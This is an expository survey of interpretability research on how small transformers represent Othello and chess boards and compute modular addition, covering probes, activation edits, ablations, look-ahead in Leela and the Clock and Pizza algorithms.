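The network's method for finding empty squares comes closest to a general procedure. Discs never leave the board, so the network only has to check whether the square's token has occurred. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about each move to later positions. Nanda and colleagues compared the vector these heads write for a move with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. The average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite, so the heads in effect write "not empty". A probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's attention heads and 98.9% immediately after them.

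*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces the routes in more detail. For each of the 60 playable squares, the first MLP appears to have one neuron that fires only when that square is the most recent move. One attention head passes on the second most recent move, and another passes on the third. The note identifies heads that could pass on older moves but does not trace them.

### Copying colours forward

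Disc colours are harder to work out because they change during the game. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's moves. This suits a network that encodes discs as "mine" and "yours".

A linear probe can also read which discs the latest move flipped. To test whether the network uses this "flipped" signal, researchers picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted its "flipped" direction from the activations. If the network uses the signal, it should now predict moves for a board on which that disc kept its old colour. It largely did, with 0.486 errors per case compared with 1.686 without the subtraction.

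This edit removed 71% of the errors, compared with about 96% when the earlier experiment edited a disc's colour directly. The effect is also hard to attribute to the "flipped" signal alone. A disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who made the last move, so it always counts as "yours" for the next player. The "flipped" and "yours" directions may overlap, in which case subtracting one also weakens the other.

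In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, Maar suggests how the network works out the board without replaying the game. Each layer produces a rough estimate of the board after every move. The attention heads of the next layer then take something like a weighted average of a disc's colour over the previous moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc.

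In Maar's example, the network represented D3 as white at move 18, although D3 had turned black at move 16. At move 19, the second layer's attention heads drew mainly on move 16 and corrected D3 to black. The MLP in the same layer then changed D3 back to white, because move 19 had flipped it.

To test how much this account explains, Maar reduced the activations to the signals in the account plus an average activation, then ran the attention layers on the result. For occupied squares, a probe on the layers' output gave the same colour as in the intact network 81.8% of the time. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, move number and square. Maar calls the account a rough approximation of what the heads do.

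If later positions draw on the boards stored at earlier ones, training should favor storing them. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) offers some support for this. It compares an ordinary six-layer Othello network with a "myopic" one, whose computation at each move is not trained to help predictions at later moves. The myopic network represented the board much less well. It was also harder to train and worse at predicting moves, so its poorer board representation might partly reflect a weaker network in general.

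### Legal moves before a correct board

If the network always derived its moves from the board, a correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. To check this, Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right with the first layer at which the network's top predictions, read out from that layer, were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30 onward, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as the game went on.

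The pattern remained when only 90% of the board had to be right, and when only the discs that make each move legal had to be right. These looser criteria matter because the network may not need all 64 squares.

A shortcut late in the game would explain this. Few squares are empty by then, and most of them are legal moves, so the network could predict well from which squares are empty and some simple fact about the surrounding discs. Yet its internal representation of the board still affects its predictions. When Nanda and colleagues edited that representation after move 30, the network averaged 0.112 errors per case, measured against the legal moves on the edited board, compared with 1.988 without an edit. They suggest that several circuits work in parallel, or that early layers produce a quick prediction which later layers refine using the board.

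A successful edit here shows that the model's board representation can change its predicted moves, but not how much an ordinary late-game prediction depends on that representation. Adding a vector at every layer might be enough to outweigh a shortcut. That would fit Hazineh and colleagues' finding that single-layer edits have less effect late in the game.

### One neuron's rule

In 2024 Lin and colleagues argued that Othello-GPT works out the board with a bag of heuristics. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* examines the best-documented example, neuron 421 in the second layer. This neuron responds to a disc on A4, at the top edge of the board, and affects the model's representation of the three squares directly below.

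1. When A4 is the latest move, the token's own vector and a first-layer neuron that detects A4 both excite neuron 421.
2. Three attention heads in the first layer carry information about whether B4 occurred earlier in the list. If it did not, another first-layer neuron fires and suppresses neuron 421. The neuron also stays silent when C4 is empty, but the case study doesn't trace how.
3. If neuron 421 fires, it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", meaning that they belong to the player who has just taken A4.

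This is a reasonable guess. A disc on A4 often traps the discs below it, and any of them that already belonged to that player are "yours" anyway. But the move may have trapped discs along the top row or a diagonal instead, and the rule doesn't check for this. Here is what happened in 50 test games:

| B4 and C4 after a move on A4 | Games | Neuron 421 |
|---|---|---|
| Both "yours" | 37 | Fires, correctly |
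| At least one empty | 6 | Stays silent |
| At least one "mine" | 7 | Fires, wrongly |

In the seven games where the rule misfired, the network reached the correct colours later than usual, but still by the fifth layer. In the case study's first game, the rule accounted for 20–25% of the second layer's switch of C4 to "yours". Two other neurons that push discs below A4 the same way supplied another 30% of the MLP's direct contribution.

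So the network reaches the right colour by adding up contributions from rules that can each be wrong. The bag-of-heuristics hypothesis predicts this, but the evidence comes from tracing contributions along the probe's directions, and the case study did not test the neuron's role by silencing it. It is an extrapolation to say that the rest of the board works the same way, and Lin and colleagues said they could not rule out that the network also uses a succinct algorithm alongside the rules.

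They also found neurons in later layers that use the board to identify legal moves. *othello gpt 1* (2025) describes one that fires when F2 is empty, F3 is "theirs" and F4 is "mine", and then promotes F2 as a legal move. When Lin and colleagues silenced such neurons in the middle and later layers, the probability of the associated move fell by 1.5% on average, while the probabilities of other squares hardly changed.

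Unlike neuron 421's rule, the F2 rule is never wrong, because that arrangement always makes F2 legal. There are only about a thousand such arrangements on the board, and a network with a neuron for each would have the complete rule for legal moves as a list of cases. "Heuristic" is therefore a better description of the neurons that work out colours than of those that identify legal moves.

### Switching off the rule-following neurons

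Maar tested whether simple rules could explain the flips. In the D3 example, a single neuron had made the change. Its weights suggest that it detects a new disc on F5, G6 or H7 that traps a diagonal line ending at C2. Maar defined a family of such rules, each specifying the disc at the far end of the line, the direction and the number of discs to flip. Maar then used 10,000 games to match neurons to rules.

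For each move, Maar then kept only the neurons whose rules applied and replaced all the others with their average activations. If the rules described the neurons well, the remaining neurons should have flipped the right discs. Keeping them worked no better than replacing every neuron with its average, except in later layers, where many neurons counted as rule-following and so were kept.

Maar offers this as "mild evidence against" the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, and adds that the code may contain a bug. Maar's definition also excludes rules like neuron 421's, which depends on whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not on the colour of the pieces there. A network that relied on many such rules could fail this test and still be a bag of heuristics.

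In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues derived rules from data by training a decision tree for every neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network stayed accurate when such neurons' activations were replaced with their trees' predictions, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they were replaced with their averages, especially in the sixth and seventh layers.

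They also ran a more specific test. For each playable square they chose two arrangements that would make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They silenced the neurons whose trees responded to one arrangement, then compared positions where only that arrangement made the move legal with positions where only the other did. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4-by-4 block:

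| After silencing the neurons | Targeted arrangement | Other arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% |

The neurons matter more for the arrangements that their trees describe. When all 60 squares are included, the difference in the last row shrinks to 5.8% against 1.5%, which suggests that squares near the centre share more of their neurons. Even in the table's results, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of the targeted cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that there are other mechanisms they have not found.

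These results are consistent with Maar's. Singh and colleagues used ablations to test how the network identifies legal moves once it has a board, while Maar tested how it updates the colours. Singh and colleagues describe the earlier layers, which build the board, as more distributed. There is therefore good evidence for compact rules in the last stage of the computation, but little for them in the stage before it.

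### One network, two sets of rules

*MetaOthello* trains one network on games with conflicting rules. One variant, NoMidFlip, is standard Othello except that a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. If a move traps four discs, the middle two keep their colour. Many move lists are legal in both games but lead to different boards, and the input doesn't identify the game.

The successful edits across variants already suggested that the network mostly shares one board representation between the two games, rather than using two separate procedures. Chawla and colleagues found that the more often a square's state differs between the games, the more the network's representations of that square differ. The fourth-layer MLP writes a signal almost only on the squares where the two boards conflict, and one attention head in the fifth layer passes it on.

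They tested this circuit on move lists that were legal in both games, looking only at next moves that were legal in just one of them. Before the intervention, the moves legal in standard Othello received 48% of the probability on these moves. Pushing the circuit towards standard Othello raised this to 68%, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. The same intervention on a different head in the fifth layer had no effect.

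The arrangement changes when the games have less in common. In another variant, DelFlank, the starting position is different, players place discs next to their own, and trapped discs disappear. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would be legal in standard Othello by the tenth move. When Chawla and colleagues gave the network longer lists of moves that were legal in both games, it mostly represented the standard board. Probes read that board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with about 67%. Steering the network towards DelFlank worked in the second and third layers but not in the fifth. In the second layer, it raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77.4%.

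The network thus reuses what the games have in common and adds components where they conflict. This takes fewer components than separate rules for each game would, though the shared part could still consist of heuristics. The circuit determines which game's moves the network predicts, but the experiments don't show how the network computes the flips within either game.

### Illegal moves

An exact algorithm would never make an illegal move, but Othello-GPT occasionally does. Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games by sampling from its own predictions, and 885 of them were legal throughout. The other 115 are consistent with the network using imperfect rules to work out the board, but they are weak evidence for this, because sampling will sometimes pick a move to which the network gives a very low probability.

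Cao and colleagues then tested whether they could detect an illegal move in the move list from the network's activations. They distinguished three violations: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any discs, and making a move that would be legal only for the other player. A linear probe on the sixth layer's output separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. A second probe, which classified each move as legal or as one of the three violations, was 77.6% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing.

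They also tried a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activation moves from one position to the next:

d(t) = ‖z(t) − z(t − 1)‖

Here z(t) is the activation at move t. Illegal moves tend to produce unusually short steps. Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time. The best version, which measured steps between the features of a sparse autoencoder, reached about 75%.

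None of this shows that the network checks whether the moves it receives are legal. Its training games contained only legal moves, so training did not reward such a check. A move that traps nothing also flips nothing, and the step may be short because less of the board changes. The detector did best on violations of this kind, at about 76%, as expected if that explanation is right. Researchers could help settle the matter with an intervention that pushes an activation towards one of the violations, then check whether the next predictions change accordingly. Cao and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

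## Chess: board state, player skill and looking ahead

The Othello edits work best on a network trained on random games. Two experiments from 2024 used chess networks trained on games in which the players were trying to win. One edited a language model's record of the current board. The other looked for future moves inside a chess network that receives the board as input.

### A board inside a text predictor

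In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million. Both take each game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predict it one character at a time. "Nf3" gives the knight's destination but not its starting square, so a model has to infer more than it would from the notation Toshniwal and colleagues used.

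The networks made legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because all 100 games in a random sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square with 13 classes, one for an empty square and one for each of the six kinds of piece on each side. Using separate probes for White's turns and Black's turns kept the labels relative to the player about to move, as in Othello. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger network and 99.1% in the smaller one, compared with about 75% for probes on networks with random weights.

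That baseline is high partly because empty squares are common and easy to guess. The difference is clearer for bishops, for which the probes' F1 score was about 0.48 in the random networks and at least 0.985 in the trained ones. F1 penalises both missed pieces and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

### Erasing a piece

To test whether the network uses this board, Karvonen found the piece that the network was about to move, say a white pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's "my pawn on c2" direction from the residual stream at several layers. The text of the game stayed the same. Karvonen then sampled five moves from the edited network and checked whether they would be legal if the pawn were gone. These are the results for 5,000 positions:

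| Network | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The unedited networks score only about 41% in the last column because the test removes the piece they were going to move. An edit that only suppressed moves by the c2 pawn would therefore also raise the legal rate, even if the network still treated c2 as occupied.

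The real-board column helps close it. A move that is legal only with the pawn removed must need c2 to be empty, like a queen move from d3 to c2. The edited 16-layer network's two legal rates differ by 6.6 percentage points, so at least 6.6% of its moves were of this kind.

The edit is still cruder than the ones in Othello. After Karvonen erased the c2 pawn, the other pawns also became less distinct in the probes' output. Choosing the best edit strength for each position raised the legal-move rate to about 98%, but that is an upper bound because the strengths were chosen by checking the resulting moves.

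### Forcing illegal moves

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) challenge the idea that such networks have learned the rules. They trained 24 chess networks, some on Karvonen's Lichess games, and had each play Black against an adversary. The adversary picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

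The ordinary next-token predictor trained on the Lichess games almost always makes legal moves in normal play, but the adversary forced it into an illegal move in just under 40% of games, and in 86% when the games began with 60 random moves. So the rules the network learned are inexact, and they fail more often on positions unlike its training data.

Balogh and Jelasity also argue that the board a probe reads has little causal connection to the predicted moves. When the adversary instead chose moves that confused the probe, this network made an illegal move in only about 6% of games. Just 19% of those illegal moves would have been legal on the probe's board. The network played the rest even though they were illegal on that board too.

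This part of the challenge is weaker because their probes read only the last layer and they didn't edit activations. Karvonen had also edited the 8-layer network one layer at a time. The rate of legal moves reached 85.5% with edits at layer 5 but only 42.5% at layer 8, barely above the rate without an edit. As in Othello, the last layer seems to be too late for the board representation to affect the move. A weak connection in that layer is compatible with a strong one in the middle of the network.

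### Finding board features without labels

Karvonen's probes needed labelled boards. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested whether sparse autoencoders could find the same facts without labels. This approach is called dictionary learning because it tries to build a list of the features a network uses. Board games suit the test because researchers know many of the features that should be on the list.

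They used two scores. For coverage, they found the single feature that best detected each fact, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged these features' F1 scores. For reconstruction, they tried to rebuild the whole board from all the features that were at least 95% precise for some fact.

| Method, chess network | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
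| Sparse autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Reconstruction can be much higher than coverage if a feature responds to a knight on f3 only in certain configurations of pieces. One such feature misses many of these knights, but several together detect most of them. Some features captured relations, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. These scores measure only what the features detect, and Davis and colleagues largely failed when they tried to edit a chess network with such features.

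### Inferring how good the players are

The rules of chess determine the board from the list of moves, but a player's skill can only be estimated from the quality of many moves, since the game record doesn't include ratings. The estimate helps predict the next moves because a beginner and an expert will often continue the same position differently.

Karvonen trained a probe to tell whether White's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, was below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was 90.5% accurate on the 16-layer network and 69.3% on a random one. The task leaves out the middle of the range, where most of the games lie. An earlier probe that predicted the rating itself beat the random network by a much less impressive margin, with an average error of 150 points against 215.

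The intervention uses a skill vector, the difference between the average activations in 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones:

v = mean(h, strong players) − mean(h, weak players)

Karvonen added v to the activations or subtracted it, at every character and in several layers, and had the network play 5,000 games per condition against the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish. Some games began from the usual position and others after 20 random moves. A draw counts as half a win.

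| Network and start | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, usual start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, usual start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The losses after subtraction are less informative, because almost any damage to a network would make it play worse chess. Karvonen found that more than 98% of the edited networks' moves were still legal, which rules out severe damage. Damage is a less plausible explanation for the rise in win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.

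Karvonen argues that 20 random moves look like the work of very weak players, so the network predicts more weak play. The skill probe supports this, as it classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Adding the vector would then correct the network's estimate of the players' skill and let it use ability it already had. In games from the usual starting position, the estimate would need less correction. However, the vector is only a difference of averages, so it could also encode other differences between strong and weak players' games.

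Later work has studied skill as a known input. Maia-3, a chess network that imitates human players, receives the rating directly and doesn't have to infer it. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, ablated each of its 128 attention heads at ratings from 700 to 2500 and calculated the average depth of their effect on a move:

depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

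As the rating increased, this average rose by 0.88 of a layer in an eight-layer network for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once. It also rose by 0.2 to 0.3 of a layer for blunders, which become less likely at higher ratings, so the shift doesn't simply follow the network's confidence in a move.

### Moves that nobody has played yet

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine, not a language model. Its neural network receives the current board directly, with one token for each square, and gives a probability for every legal move. The full engine combines this network with an external search that tries out moves and replies. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched the search off and tested whether the network considers future moves by itself in a single pass through its 15 layers.

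In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network chooses the sacrifice by looking ahead, information at h4 should affect that choice, although the rook isn't there yet.

Many chess positions don't require looking ahead, so the study started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded any in which a much smaller network gave one of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. Of the rest, it kept the roughly 22,500 in which Leela gave all of these moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. The results concern hard positions that Leela gets right, and provide little evidence of how often it looks ahead in ordinary games.

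The activations used for patching came from the same position with one detail changed, such as an added pawn. The researchers chose a change that made Leela's best move bad but hardly affected the smaller network's output. They then patched one square at one layer at a time and measured how far the log-odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), fell.

At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle other than the two landing squares and the changed square lowered the log-odds by only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

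Attention head L12H12, in layer 12, appears to carry information from the third move's landing square back to the first's. Setting the single attention weight between those squares to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Ablating the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's landing square, t₃, given the first move's, t₁. It scores each square y by combining the activations at the two squares:

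P(t₃ = y) = softmax(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

U, V and c are learned. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a random network.

Karvonen's edit tests a more definite prediction than this patching does. Once a pawn is removed, the rules determine which moves should be legal, whereas Jenner and colleagues measured only a fall in the odds of the correct move, which general damage to the network could also cause. Their evidence against that explanation is that patching at other squares had much smaller effects. The experiments also concern different kinds of state, since a pawn on c2 is a fact about the game so far, while a rook on h4 is a possibility that the network would have to compute.

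### Search or learned patterns

The importance of h4 could also have a simpler explanation. The network might have learned to recognise a mating pattern that involves a knight sacrifice and a rook able to reach h4. A detector for that pattern would also need information from h4, so patching the square would disrupt it.

Another ablation makes it less likely that Leela relies on a very simple detector. Leela has attention heads that follow the moves of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that would land there. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The result is consistent with the network computing what a rook could do from h4.

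However, the main effects are much weaker when the opponent's reply doesn't land on the same square as the first move. The two squares match in 83% of the selected puzzles, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found the same dependence in longer puzzles. L12H12 played a similar role for the third, fifth and seventh moves, but it responded mainly to certain patterns of landing squares. Cruz could not determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

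Search also requires comparing different lines of play, but Jenner and colleagues tested only one line per puzzle. Cruz used 609 positions with two roughly equal options. Disrupting the third move of one option often made the first move of the other more likely, as expected if the network compared their consequences.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, split a newer Leela network into sparse features and compared the 100 most influential features for each of its two top moves. The sets overlapped by only 7% on average, which suggests that the network evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel. Its evaluations are not always reliable. In one position, the network preferred a pawn capture (35.8% probability) to a queen move that gave immediate checkmate (28.8%), although a one-move search would have found the checkmate.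 Ablating a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, raised the queen move's probability to 90.6%.

Such failures don't always mean that look-ahead is missing. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of Jenner and colleagues' network favoured the right move but the final output did not. The three tests gave similar patterns on these puzzles, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The late layers tended to replace sacrifices with safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations at layer 13 to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

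They conclude that a learned preference for safety overrides the solution that look-ahead finds. But on a broader set of puzzles, the same push also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general shift towards aggressive moves, which are often correct in puzzles.

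## Modular addition: a small network whose algorithm was recovered

Researchers have explained only parts of the computation in Othello and chess networks, but they have come much closer to a complete account for modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. A meeting that starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours ends at 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In symbols, 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). The 12 is the modulus, and any other whole number can take its place.

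### From memorising to generalising

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons on addition modulo 113. The input has three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and the network predicts the answer c at the equals sign. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

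There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network trained on 30% of them and was tested on the rest. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100% while accuracy on the test pairs stayed low, as one would expect if the network had memorised the training pairs. Accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Memorisation can't explain the later accuracy, so the network must have learned something more general.

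### The Clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure from the network's weights and activations. They called it Fourier multiplication, but most later papers call it the Clock algorithm. It has three steps.

1. Turn each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once. With k = 14, they go round 14 times. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, and does the same for b.

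2. Multiply these cosines and sines to get the angle of the sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. Compare the result with the angle of every possible answer c:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The last expression reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is 0 or a multiple of 113. The right answer is the only c between 0 and 112 that satisfies this.

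An ordinary clock makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Each hour is 30°, so 10 becomes 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and 3 becomes 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. Step 2 gives

cosine of the sum = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

sine of the sum = (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the angle for 1 o'clock. In step 3, the score for c = 1 is 0.866² + 0.5² = 1. The score is 0.866 for the next hour, c = 2, and −1 for c = 7, which is opposite 1 on the clock.

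The network's token vectors carry out step 1. Step 2 needs products. An attention head can compute them because it multiplies an attention weight by a vector, and both depend on the inputs. Two of the four heads each compute these products for one frequency, and the other two mainly strengthen the circular signals. The neurons do the rest of step 2. Once the cosine and sine of the total are available, step 3 is only a weighted sum, so the output weights can do it alone.

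### Why the network needs several frequencies

With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency hardly separates the right answer from the closest wrong ones. At k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. Other frequencies give similarly high scores to different wrong answers. The network of Nanda and colleagues therefore adds the scores from five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

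Take 100 + 50 = 150, which is 37 (mod 113). At frequency 14, the answers 45 and 53 score almost as high as 37:

| Frequency | c = 37 (right) | c = 45 | c = 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1.000 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5.000 | 1.395 | 2.590 |

Frequency 35 rules out 45 but not 53, which loses most of its support at frequencies 41 and 52. The right answer is the only one that every frequency supports fully. (The sums give each frequency equal weight, whereas the trained network weights them somewhat differently.)

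Larger moduli don't require many more frequencies. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove that randomly chosen frequencies give the right answer a clear lead with high probability, even if their number grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in the networks they trained followed this trend.

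### Removing frequencies

If this account is right, removing the key frequencies should make the network fail, while removing everything else should not hurt its performance. Nanda and colleagues measured performance with the test loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. The loss is 0 for a perfect network and 4.73 for one that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

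They removed every component outside the key frequencies from the trained network's logits. They also changed the neuron activations, where the output weights read the sum's angle from ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. They first kept only these directions, then removed them instead.

| Intervention | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
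| Keep only the ten directions in the activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions from the activations | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions made the network worse than random guessing. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, had different key frequencies but gave similar results. Removing the key frequencies from their logits raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all the other frequencies again lowered the loss.

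The improvements are large only in relative terms. The loss falls by 70% in the second row, but the original network already gave the right answer a probability above 99.9999%, so the change makes no practical difference to accuracy. The improvements show that the other components contribute only a little noise.

In a stricter test, Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of individual neurons with values computed from formulas. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing all 433 neurons' activations raised the loss by only 3%. Maar's attempt to reduce Othello-GPT's neurons to simple rules mostly failed a comparable test, so the explanation of the addition network is much more complete.

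### What happens before the jump

Nanda and colleagues then used the key frequencies to study earlier stages of training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while test accuracy still looks flat. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits, so it falls as the Clock circuit becomes able to solve the task. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. It is low if the network has memorised those pairs and rises as the network relies more on the circuit for them.

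These measures divide training into three phases:

- During the first 1,400 passes, training loss and excluded loss both fall, while restricted loss stays high. The network is memorising.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises. The circuit is forming, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly change.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised solution disappears and test loss suddenly drops.

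The jump in test performance therefore comes after most of the circuit has formed. Nanda and colleagues attribute the last phase to weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The circuit solves the task with smaller weights than the memorised solution, so the penalty favours it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. With enough training data, test performance improved without a delay.

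These measures could not have predicted the jump, because only the finished network shows which frequencies to keep. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied how the frequencies arise in a simpler network without attention. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, which grow at different rates. The frequency that comes to dominate tends to be one that starts out strong and whose input and output weights are already nearly aligned. During grokking, weight decay then removes the others. At the end of the memorising phase, the only unseen pairs the network could answer were training pairs in reverse order, such as 5 + 3 after training on 3 + 5. *Probability-Signature Dynamics*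 (2026) argues that earlier work had not fully explained why training on this task should lead to circular representations, and tries to derive them from the statistics of the training data.

### The Pizza algorithm

The circles in the token vectors were among the first clues to the Clock algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that a network can have the same kind of circles and perfect accuracy without multiplying its inputs. For addition modulo 59, they compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights they fixed to a constant. Constant attention can only add the two token vectors, so the second network can't form the Clock's products in its attention layer.

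It starts by averaging the two points on the circle. The average lies inside the circle, at

½(Eₐ + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Here Eₐ is the point for a. The bracketed term on the right points in the direction at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front determines how far the average is from the centre, and if it is negative, the average lies on the opposite side.

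Three pairs of hours that add up to 1 o'clock show how this works:

| Pair | Direction of average | Distance from centre | Direction doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 3 | 15° | 0.26 | 30° |
| 11 and 2 | 15° | 0.71 | 30° |
| 9 and 4 | 195° | 0.26 | 390°, the same as 30° |

All three averages lie on one line through the centre, and doubling the angle of any of them gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. Each possible answer has its own line. The regions closest to these lines look like pizza slices, two opposite slices per answer, which gives the algorithm its name.

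The neurons do the doubling with absolute values. For any angle t,

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

and two neurons are enough to compute an absolute value, because each neuron passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. The resulting scores are

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock and Pizza scores are both highest at the correct c, but the Pizza scores shrink when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the exact centre, as do 2 and 8, so the average is the same whether the answer is 8 or 10. The network uses several circles, which compensates for this because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

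Trained networks spread the doubling over many neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explain how these neurons work together. Each one has its own phase φ, and their combined output approximates an integral over all phases:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the integral runs once around the circle. The neurons approximate this integral as a sum of rectangles under the curve, with one rectangle per neuron. In the network examined most closely, the sum differed from the true integral by only 3% to 5%.

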